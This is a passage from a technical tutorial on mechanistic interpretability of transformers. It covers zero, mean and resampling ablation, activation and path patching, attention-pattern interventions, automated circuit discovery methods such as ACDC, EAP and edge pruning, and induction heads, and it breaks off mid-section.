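Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give very different results for the same head. Suppose a head adds 5 to an attention score in a later layer when a name is repeated and 4 when it isn't, and half of the texts repeat a name. On a text with a repeated name, zero ablation lowers the score by 5, mean ablation by 0.5, and resampling from a text without the repetition by 1. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the head to write anything. Mean ablation tests whether it needs the head's output to vary with the text, and resampling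 tests whether it needs the specific difference between two texts.

Resampling is usually the best choice for explaining why Head 9.9 attends to "Mary" rather than "John". But it would miss a contribution that is the same on every text, which may be what a researcher needs to find to explain why many heads always attend to the first token.

### Restoring and corrupting

Activation patching extends resampling to work in both directions. It needs a clean text, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted text, on which it doesn't. A researcher can copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and see whether the behaviour disappears, or copy one from the clean run into the corrupted run and see whether it returns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the first "noising" and the second "denoising", although neither has to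 involve random noise. It stresses that the two directions are not symmetric.

Suppose component C produces the answer using signals from components A and B, and a researcher patches only A:

| How C uses the signals | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | The behaviour disappears | Nothing changes, because B is still corrupted |
| C needs either A or B | Nothing changes, because B still works | The behaviour returns |

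Corrupting one component at a time therefore reveals A and B only in the first circuit, while restoring one at a time reveals them only in the second.

Attention scores act as an AND because they multiply a query by a key. Suppose that along the direction a head uses, the query is 3 and the key is 2 on the clean text, and both are 0 on the corrupted text. The clean score is 6. Corrupting only the query in the clean run lowers the score to 0 × 2 = 0, which shows that the query matters. Restoring only the query in the corrupted run doesn't reveal this, because the score is still 3 × 0 = 0. An OR arises when two earlier heads write the same signal into the query and either one is enough.

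Restoring a later component can also recover an output when restoring an earlier component it depends on does not. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's saved value already includes the effect of the clean head's output. Restoring only the head does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

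The two directions correspond to the indirect and direct effects that Vig and colleagues defined. Corrupting a head in the clean run measures its indirect effect. Restoring the head in the corrupted run leaves the direct effect, so the amount recovered is the total effect minus the direct effect. This amount equals the indirect effect only if the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In their gender study, the two effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is nonlinear.

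Researchers often say that corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels its patching modes this way. Either conclusion is justified only for the pair of texts tested. A failed patch is also hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the clean value may not fit the corrupted context, or that several redundant circuits may exist, and recommends patching in unrelated values as a control.

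### Path patching

Patching Head 7.9's output changes the input of every later component. If the model's answer changes, Head 7.9 may have acted through Head 9.9's query, through Head 8.6, or directly on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where ordinary patching can't show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B amplifies the result.

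Path patching limits the change to one route. This is how Wang and colleagues' procedure would test the route from Head 7.9 to Head 9.9's query at the final "to":

1. Run the model on the original text and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the counterfactual text and save Head 7.9's output at "to".
3. Run it on the original text again, with Head 7.9's output from step 2 in place of its usual one. Hold all other heads at their outputs from step 1, but let the MLPs and LayerNorms recompute. Save the query that Head 9.9 now computes at "to".
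4. Run it on the original text once more, changing only Head 9.9's query at "to" to the saved one. Let everything after that query recompute normally.
5. Compare the logit difference (the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John") with its value in step 1, and average the change over many pairs of texts.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 stops the change from reaching Head 9.9 through the heads in layer 8. In step 4, Head 7.9 has its original output again, so the change can affect the answer only through the query. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs.

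To test a key instead, a researcher replaces the earlier head's output at "Mary" and saves Head 9.9's key there. To test a value, the researcher does the same but saves the value. In step 4, the researcher can also record Head 9.9's attention weights to see whether the route affects the pattern as well as the answer.

The route is "direct" only in that it avoids other heads. Because the MLPs are recomputed in step 3, the result includes any effect Head 7.9 has on Head 9.9 through an MLP. Composition scores between heads leave these effects out. Repeating the experiment with the MLPs frozen as well would separate them from the rest of the result.

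Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of routes. They treat the model as if each route from input to output had its own copy of the text. The routes that a hypothesis names as important receive the original text, and all the others receive the counterfactual. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change. They summarise the result as

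$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the unimportant routes altered}}{\text{average change with all routes altered}} .$$

One experiment on GPT-2 small used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. Treating only heads 9.1 and 8.8 as important recovered 72.8% on the experiment's measure, and treating eight heads as important recovered 98.0%.

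A high score doesn't mean the list of heads is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them explains the output perfectly, even though the other components are also part of the mechanism.

### Replacing only queries, keys or values

Replacing a head's whole output combines the effects of changing where the head attends and what it copies. To separate these effects, researchers replace the head's queries, keys or values individually. Replacing the query at a token such as "to" affects only where that token attends, while replacing the key at a token such as "Mary" can affect where that token and every later token attend.

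In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) copied values from one run of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, into another. Each image was a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the model had to answer a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The copied values came from a run with a different image and a different question, such as one about a heart. They arranged the panels so that each kind of information the copied values might carry would lead to a different letter.

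- **Queries.** With queries from the second run in eight heads, the model gave the letter inside the heart in its own image in 81.0% of cases. The queries had carried the request.
- **Keys.** With the image keys from the second run in eight heads, it looked for the star where the other image had one, and gave the letter at that place in its own image in 83.1% of cases. The keys had carried the layout.
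- **Both.** With both replaced, it gave the letter from its own image at the place where the other image had its heart, in 95.0% of cases.

Replacing the values that a similar group of heads read from the image left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues explain that these values carry a panel's location, which was the same in both images. Because patching can't reveal information that both runs share, this result doesn't show that the values are unimportant.

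To avoid picking heads that worked by luck, they ranked heads on 200 pairs of runs, chose the number of heads using another 100, and reported results on 500 more. Replacing the full outputs of the 16 best heads changed the answer to the expected letter in 85.9% of these 500 pairs, compared with at most 0.1% for 16 random heads from the same layers.

### Freezing and replaying a pattern

Researchers can also intervene on the attention weights themselves. Freezing every pattern isolates V-composition, because a change to an early component can still reach later layers through values and MLPs but can't alter where any head attends. Replaying does the reverse by taking a pattern recorded in one run and imposing it on another, whose values stay as they were.

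In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) used both interventions on multiple-choice questions that their models answered correctly until a persuasive passage argued for a wrong option. They found that Head 17.24 in Llama-3 8B copies whichever option it attends to. Replacing the head's whole output with its output from the run without the passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average. Replacing only its attention pattern raised it by 42.10 points. So most of the head's effect came from attending to the wrong option, and relatively little from changes in the values it read.

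They then asked whether earlier layers changed the answer by changing this attention. They compared persuasive passages with versions in which a phrase such as "a person" replaced the name of the wrong answer. First, they copied an earlier attention layer's output from one run into the other, at the tokens of the answer options, and recorded how the answer changed. Two further runs tested the explanation:

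- **Replay.** They took the head's pattern from the patched run and imposed it on an untouched run, without the earlier patch. This tests whether the change in attention is enough to change the answer.
- **Freeze.** They applied the earlier patch but held the head's pattern as it was in the untouched run. This tests whether the answer can still change when the attention can't.

In Llama-3 and three other models, replaying the attention patterns reproduced much of the change in the answer, and freezing them removed much of it. In mediation analysis terms, the pattern is the mediator, so replaying it measures the indirect effect of the earlier patch and freezing it measures the direct effect.

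Both runs are needed because replaying the new pattern tests whether it is sufficient for the effect, while freezing the pattern tests whether the change is necessary. If replaying reproduced the whole effect but freezing removed none of it, the new pattern would be sufficient, but so would another route. If replaying did nothing but freezing removed the whole effect, the pattern would have to change together with something else, perhaps the values. Sun and colleagues found neither extreme, which is consistent with the effect travelling mainly, but not entirely, through attention.

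The design does not depend on model size, and the attention experiment by Vig and colleagues was already a kind of replay in GPT-2. In that experiment, however, there was no earlier patch to explain, because the text caused the change in the attention pattern.

### Blocking one link

The narrowest intervention on a pattern stops one token from attending to another. A researcher sets the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity before softmax, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. The other weights then grow so that they still sum to one:

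$$A'_{im} = \frac{A_{im}}{1-A_{ij}}\quad (m\neq j).$$

If a head's attention scores for three tokens are 3, 1 and 0, blocking the first token before softmax changes the weights from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The head loses what it read from the first token, but it also reads more than six times as much from the other two. Either change could explain a different answer. Setting the first weight to zero after softmax would leave the other two weights unchanged but would shrink the head's output.

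Gandikota and colleagues blocked a group of heads that carry the location of the right panel from the question to the token where the answer begins. When these heads could not attend from that token to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases. Blocking the same number of random heads in the same layers left 99.8% of answers unchanged, so the disruption alone is unlikely to explain the changed answers.

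Blocking shows that a link matters but not what passes along it. To find out, Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, combined blocking with patching in small ten-layer transformers they trained to convert a number N to base B and report the digit at position D. Blocking the answer tokens' attention to the token for D in every layer cut accuracy from 99.83% to 32.06%. The early layers mattered most. Blocking just layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73.08%, while blocking layers 4 to 9 hardly affected it.

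The vector at the D token also contained information about N and B. A simple linear readout of that vector could recover quantities such as $N/B^D$, which would be a natural intermediate step in the calculation. To test whether the answer tokens used this information, Darade and Thorat left the link open but replaced the keys and values that the answer tokens read at the D token with those from another problem. When the other problem differed only in N or only in B, every answer stayed the same. When it differed only in D, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time, so as far as the answers showed, the link carried only D.

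### Choosing the counterfactual text

A patch can trace only the differences between two texts. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", possible counterfactuals include:

| Counterfactual text | What it changes |
|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | The right name and its position |
| When **John** and **Mary** went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | The right name, which still comes first |
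| When **Alice** and **Bob** went to the store, **Carol** gave a drink to | All the names, and no name occurs twice |

A head that tracks only the position of the correct name would show no effect with the second text. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like the first two for exploring what each component does, and broad changes like the third for checking a finished circuit.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of which names to corrupt matters in GPT-2 small. They restored one head at a time and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they found at most one of the three main name-copying heads, whether they measured probability or logit difference. They found all three with almost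 every version of the method when they corrupted the first two names instead.

They also tested corrupting a token by adding random noise to its embedding. On clean texts, the name-copying heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping in the other name preserved this behaviour with the names' roles reversed. Adding noise instead split the heads' attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only 49% after noise. The noise seems to have damaged the mechanism, not just removed the information about which name was repeated.

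Adding noise to a head's input sometimes reveals an effect that swapping in a similar input misses. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' prompts about estimates, GPT-2 small continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Noise in the input lowered this to 82.5% for Head 5.6 and 83.9% for Head 6.1, while patching in a different number had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that these heads help recognise that the previous token is a number, information that the noise removes but the swap keeps. Whether the heads belong in the circuit depends on whether it is meant to explain why the model predicts a number at all or why it predicts that particular number.

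### Choosing what to measure

Most of these studies measure the logit difference or the probability of the right answer. Logits suit the residual stream better because components add to them almost directly. How much the same addition changes a probability depends on the starting probability. For example, raising one logit by 2 increases a probability of 1% to about 7%, and a probability of 30% to about 76%.

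Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Head 11.10 lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the corrupted runs of Zhang and Nanda's name-swapping test, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring the head could lower that average by at most 0.03. The measured effect of −0.022 did not reach their threshold of about −0.027, but they found the head when they used the logit difference instead.

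The logit difference does not change when a component raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally, so it is useful for studying why the model prefers one name. In corrupted runs, the model usually favours the wrong name, so a patch that only damages the model can bring the two logits closer together and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately.

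Averages can also mislead when a proposed circuit does better than the full model on some texts and worse on others, because the errors may cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' main test of their circuit has this problem, since it compares average logit differences. Measuring the size of the error on each text before averaging avoids this cancellation.

For tracing attention, the most direct measure is the attention weight itself. Like a probability, it saturates when a head gives one token nearly all its attention. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights doesn't have this problem, since

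$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = s_{ij}-s_{im},$$

which is the equivalent for attention of a logit difference. It is best to measure both the attention and the answer. A patch may move Head 9.9's attention away from "Mary" while the answer stays the same, for instance because later heads make up for the loss. Someone who measured only the answer would conclude that the patch had done nothing.

### An example from verb conjugation

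In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) used several of these methods to study how GPT-2 small chooses between "walks" and "walk" after subjects such as "Alice" or "Alice and Bob". For each head, Africa replaced its output with its output on a counterfactual text, such as one with a plural subject instead of a singular one, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two verb forms. Head 11.7 had the largest effect.

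Africa then built a circuit by adding heads in order of their effect, keeping those that improved accuracy, and resampling the outputs of all the others. For the simplest case, a single name followed by a verb, 12 heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. Other cases needed more heads:

| Setting | Heads in the circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
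| Single name | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Plural subject | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Negation ("Alice does not") | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verbs | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All variations together | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The first result is weaker than it looks because choosing between two verb forms at random already gives an accuracy of 0.50. The full model is only 0.20 better than that, and the circuit keeps three-quarters of this margin. The circuits for plural subjects and negation have accuracies close to chance. The largest circuit contains 125 of the 144 heads and still loses a fifth of the accuracy, so it barely narrows down which heads matter. Africa is also sceptical of the poor results, because a search that adds one head at a time can miss heads that work only in combination, which is another case of the AND problem.

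Africa calls the method path patching, but it is activation patching, because it replaces a head's whole output and lets every later component change in response. The method therefore identifies heads that affect the verb, but doesn't show which other heads they act through, or whether they do so by changing queries, keys or values. In the simplest setting, the text before the verb is just a name, so the heads have very few tokens to attend to. Explaining attention in this task would require longer sentences, with a second noun that a head might attend to instead of the subject, and separate patches for the queries and keys of the heads that the search found.

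## Automated search for the connections that matter

To find out which other components a head acts through, researchers have to test the connections between components, called edges. A model has far more edges than heads. Head 9.9 reads from 118 sources if the two embeddings are counted as one. Each source can affect the head's queries, keys or values, so 354 edges lead into this one head. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) puts the total for the model at 32,491. About 96% of those edges lead into a head.

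Patching an edge takes at least one run of the model for each pair of texts. With 200 pairs, testing every edge in GPT-2 small would take about 6.5 million runs.

### A hand-found circuit to test against

Developers of automated methods usually check them on tasks for which someone has already found a circuit by hand. One is IOI, the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". Another is the greater-than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied in GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should predict a number above 32. On average, it gave valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

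The circuit was found by path patching, using counterfactual texts with "01" as the start year. Several heads in layers 5 to 9, including 5.1, 5.5 and 9.1, attend from the last token to the start year and copy it. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years. When only the circuit's connections received the real start year and all others received "01", the total probability of later years still exceeded that of the other years by 72.7 points.

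### ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* turned this kind of manual search into an algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC):

1. Run the model on the counterfactual texts and save every component's output.
2. Start with all the edges in place, at the model's output, and work back towards the input.
3. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the saved counterfactual value. Leave all earlier removals in place.
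4. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage, so thousands of small amounts can add up.

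On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to the hand-found circuit and which covered all five of its component types. The version of that circuit used for this comparison has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. Some of the others may not matter, because this version connects every member of one group of components to every member of the next.

The result also depended on the settings. The 68-edge run used the probability difference instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585. ACDC's developers also measured how well it separated the hand-found circuit's edges from the rest across many thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the probability difference. Someone studying a new task has no hand-found circuit to compare against when choosing a threshold and measure.

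On IOI, one run of ACDC found nine heads, all in the known circuit of 26. It missed the negative heads, such as 10.7 and 11.10, which work against the right answer. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found these too, but it kept 443 edges and included several heads that the earlier study had not listed. When the goal was to preserve the logit difference instead, ACDC never found the negative heads, because removing them improves the score.

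ACDC also handles redundancy only partly. When either of two heads can supply a signal, ACDC removes the first one it tests and keeps the second, because the signal now depends on it. Which head appears in the circuit therefore depends on the search order.

### Estimating a patch from gradients

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating what each patch would do. Let $a$ be an activation on the clean text, such as a head's key at "Mary", and let $a'$ be its value on the counterfactual text. If $M$ is the metric, for example the logit difference, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

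$$M(a') - M(a) \;\approx\; (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

One forward pass on each of the two texts gives all the activations. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives all the derivatives. These three passes are enough to produce an estimate for every component.

The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation, and softmax often breaks this assumption. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens and gives "Mary" a score of 8 and the other token a score of 0, so the weight on "Mary" is $p = 0.9997$. The counterfactual key would lower the score for "Mary" to 0 and the weight to 0.5. If the logit difference rises by 4 for each unit of attention on "Mary", the patch would actually lower it by 2.0.

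The gradient of the weight with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.000335. Attribution patching multiplies this by the change of −8 and predicts that the weight will fall by 0.0027 and the logit difference by 0.01. It underestimates the effect by a factor of about 190. Adding the next term of the Taylor series would raise the predicted fall in the weight only to 0.013.

This is a serious problem for tracing attention, because the queries and keys seem not to matter in the heads that attend most decisively. The gradient can also overestimate an effect. If two scores start out equal, the gradient is 0.25, so raising one score by 8 gives a predicted attention weight of 2.5, even though weights cannot exceed 1.

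Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, proposed a repair as part of a method called AtP\*. For a changed query or key, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. For the query at token $i$, the estimate becomes

$$\sum_j \big(A'_{ij}-A_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}},$$

where $A'_{ij}$ is the attention weight with the new query. A key affects every later token that could attend to it, so its estimate also adds up these destinations. In the example, the weight changes by −0.50 and the estimate is −2.0, which is correct. Doing this for all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

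AtP\* also handles direct and indirect effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers. Its real effect is 0.2, but if the gradient overstates the reduction as 2.0, the estimate is zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates so that the component no longer scores zero.

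Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, not on GPT-2. Many of the important components that plain attribution patching missed were queries and keys, and recomputing the softmax recovered a large share of them. They recommend using the estimates to rank components, then actually patching the top candidates. This removes false positives but doesn't find important components ranked near the bottom, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound what the ranking could have missed.

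### From components to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to edges. Because the residual stream is a sum, patching the edge from component $u$ to a head's query changes the query's input by exactly the change in $u$'s output. The score of the edge is therefore

$$(o_u' - o_u)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v},$$

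where $o_u$ is the output of $u$ and $x_v$ is the input to the query, key, value or MLP that reads it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) calculates this for every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

EAP was better than ACDC at distinguishing the edges of hand-found circuits from other edges on two of three tasks. This is surprising because ACDC actually patches edges, while EAP only estimates the effect of doing so. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that EAP succeeds anyway because choosing a circuit depends more on ranking the edges well than on estimating the exact sizes of their effects.

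EAP inherits the problem with saturated softmax. It also cannot use KL divergence as its metric, because the divergence between the unpatched model and itself is at its minimum of zero, where every gradient is zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced EAP-IG, a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients to ease both problems. ACC++ applies the same technique to a single head's softmax. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two texts in several proportions, usually five, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. If blending moved the score for "Mary" evenly from 0 to 8 in the example above, EAP-IG with five steps would predict a fall of 0.30 in the attention weight, compared with 0.0027 from plain EAP and a real fall of 0.50.

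### Do the circuits work?

Matching a hand-found circuit is an imperfect test, because the people who found it may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* instead measured faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when every edge outside the circuit takes its counterfactual value. A score of 1 means all of the performance remains, and 0 means the model does no better than on the counterfactual text.

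On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were as faithful as EAP's or more so:

- **Greater-than:** EAP-IG was ahead by about 0.1 for small circuits.
- **Naming a capital's country:** It was ahead by at least 0.2 at every size.
- **Subject–verb agreement:** EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP ranked the edge from the embeddings to the layer-0 MLP too low.
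- **IOI:** With logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 0.8.

The same study shows why overlap can mislead. The circuit for naming a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country have a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical sets of nodes. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

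All the methods so far give each edge a score or a yes-or-no test. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) instead train a number between 0 and 1 for every edge. At 1 the edge carries its clean value, at 0 it carries the counterfactual one, and in between it carries a mixture of the two. Training keeps the predictions close to the full model's while pushing most of the numbers to 0, and the edges that end up near 1 form the circuit. Because all the numbers change together, the method can account for edges that matter only in combination.

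They compared three methods on IOI prompts built from 30 templates, with each circuit keeping about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. Lower divergence means predictions closer to the full model's:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

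Picking one of the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits both did worse than guessing. The gap was much smaller when all the prompts used one template, which may be why EAP looked better in earlier tests. Bhaskar and colleagues did not include EAP-IG.

Edge pruning needs more memory than the gradient estimates, and on a few hundred prompts EAP is over a hundred times faster. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines the two methods, using EAP with a very low threshold to discard the least promising edges and then running edge pruning on the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were only slightly less faithful than those from edge pruning alone.

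### Keeping token positions apart

Most of these searches give each edge one total score across all tokens, which loses information that attention tracing needs. For example, an edge into a head's keys might score 5 at "Mary" and −5 at "John". These scores add up to zero, so the search drops the edge even though it helps the head tell the names apart.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how often scores cancel across positions on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked edges once by the sum of their scores across positions and once by the sum of the absolute values, which cannot cancel. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while repeating one ranking on different prompts changed only 3.9% of them. Summing scores also favours edges with small effects at many tokens over edges with a large effect at one.

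Position-aware edge attribution patching scores each edge separately at each token. It also adds edges between tokens, so it can distinguish the key at "Mary" from the key at "John", and both from the query at the final "to". For these edges, the method recomputes the head's output with the changed query, key or value before using a gradient, which avoids the saturation problem in that head. On the greater-than task, its circuits were about as faithful as EAP's but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

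Greater-than prompts all have the same length, so position 7 has the same role in each. For more varied text, Haklay and colleagues have a language model divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject and the start year, and combine scores by span. "War" and "Black Plague" then count as the same position, though they have different numbers of tokens.

### Searching without a counterfactual text

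Even with spans, the method needs a matching counterfactual for each prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that these counterfactuals are feasible to write for templates like IOI but much harder for natural text or problems with several steps.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and train the gates to improve next-token prediction on ordinary task data. They then continue training twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head helps with the task if its gate stays high both times, interferes if its gate stays low both times, and is irrelevant if its gate follows the push.

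The tests used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, not GPT-2, where the method would need only 144 gates. Turning off heads labelled as helpful made the right answers less likely, while turning off those labelled as interfering made the right answers more likely. About 53% of heads helped with mathematics, compared with 26% for syntax, though many labels changed between training runs.

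Causal head gating scales a head's whole output, so it cannot show whether the head matters because of where it attends or what it copies. Setting a gate to 0 is also a zero ablation, so a head that writes the same vector on every text can look helpful. The method is therefore best for choosing which heads to trace on material without templates.

### Current standings

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests these methods on the same tasks, with a public leaderboard and a private test set. It scores each method by the faithfulness of its circuits over a range of sizes, so a method cannot win by doing well at only one size. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), EAP-IG generally performs best among the automated methods on MIB.

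*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a shared task based on the benchmark, combining several methods' scores worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. For GPT-2 small, a sensible procedure is to rank edges with EAP-IG, recompute the softmax for edges into queries and keys, and then patch the top few hundred to measure their effects directly. This takes far fewer runs than patching all 32,491 edges.

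### What a found edge means

If a search keeps the edge from Head 7.9 to Head 9.9's query, then replacing Head 7.9's contribution to that query with its value from the counterfactual text would change the answer. This result doesn't show what information the edge carries, which could be the repeated name, its position, or only the fact that some name occurred twice. It also doesn't show whether the edge makes Head 9.9 attend more to "Mary" or less to "John".

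Only edges into a head's queries and keys affect where it attends, and the searches above score even these edges by their effect on the answer. The log ratio of two attention weights would be a better metric for tracing attention, and the gradient methods would work equally well with it.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a circuit that ACDC found for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't". The circuit had separate nodes for the main tokens. It included edges into Heads 4.3 and 6.0, then a route through the layer-7 MLP at "is" to Heads 9.7 and 10.9. After ACDC found these edges, the researchers still had to inspect the attention patterns to see that Heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name, and that Heads 9.7 and 10.9 later attend to "is". Together, the edges and the patterns suggest that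 the model stores information about the name at "is" and reads it from there, which neither would have shown alone.

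## Induction heads: a pattern traced to an earlier head's keys

When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises B's logit. Suppose the tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "D", an induction head attends to the first "urs", and at the second "urs" it attends to the first "ley". This lets the model complete a name that may never have appeared in its training data.

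### Finding the heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. An induction head must attend to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current token, and raise the logit of the token it attends to. Ordinary text is a poor test, since a head might attend to "ley" only because "ley" often follows "urs". In random text, no token is more likely than any other to follow a given token.

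Wang scored all of GPT-2 small's heads on the first of these properties. Each prompt was a start marker, a block of 128 random tokens, and the same block again. The token after the earlier copy is then always 127 positions back, so the score is the head's average attention weight there:

$$\mathrm{ind}(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{i\,\in\,\text{second block}} A^h_{i,\,i-127}.$$

Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 scored highest over 32 prompts. Wang took the top five heads in every model, so GPT-2 may have more or fewer than five induction heads. The score also doesn't measure whether a head copies what it attends to.

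### How a key comes to describe the previous token

The embedding of "urs" contains nothing about the "D" before it, so an earlier head has to add that information:

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head such as 4.11 attends to "D" and writes a transformed copy of D's embedding, $e_D W_{OV}$.
2. The induction head's key at "urs" reads this copy.
3. At the second "D", the induction head's query reads the embedding of "D" itself.
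4. The query and key match, so the head attends to "urs". Its OV matrix then copies "urs" to the output.

If the previous-token head puts a weight of $a$ on "D", step 4 adds this term to the induction head's attention score:

$$\tfrac{a}{8}\; e_D\, W_{QK} W_{OV}^\top\, e_D^\top .$$

Here $W_{QK}$ belongs to the induction head and $W_{OV}$ to the previous-token head. The term is large only at tokens that follow a "D", so it doesn't cancel when softmax compares scores across tokens. Only the value, not the key, has to identify "urs".

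Elhage and colleagues worked this out in a two-layer model without MLPs. One first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads read its output through their keys. On random sequences repeated three times, those second-layer heads attended as the theory predicts.

The researchers also checked the weights. If the mechanism matches each token with itself, the matrix $W_E W_{QK} W_{OV}^\top W_E^\top$ should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and so should the matrix that tests for copying. Every induction head in the model was extreme on both measures. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, but the test could still have failed, because a strong link could have had negative eigenvalues.

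The correction to their composition diagram added that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would let them match more than one token at a time. Head 5.1 in GPT-2 small, which Kissane and colleagues found to prefer longer matches, may use a similar mechanism.

### Evidence from larger models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and ran more than 50,000 head ablations to find out whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. This difference grew abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period.

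To test whether the two are connected, they changed the architecture so that each key was a trainable mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

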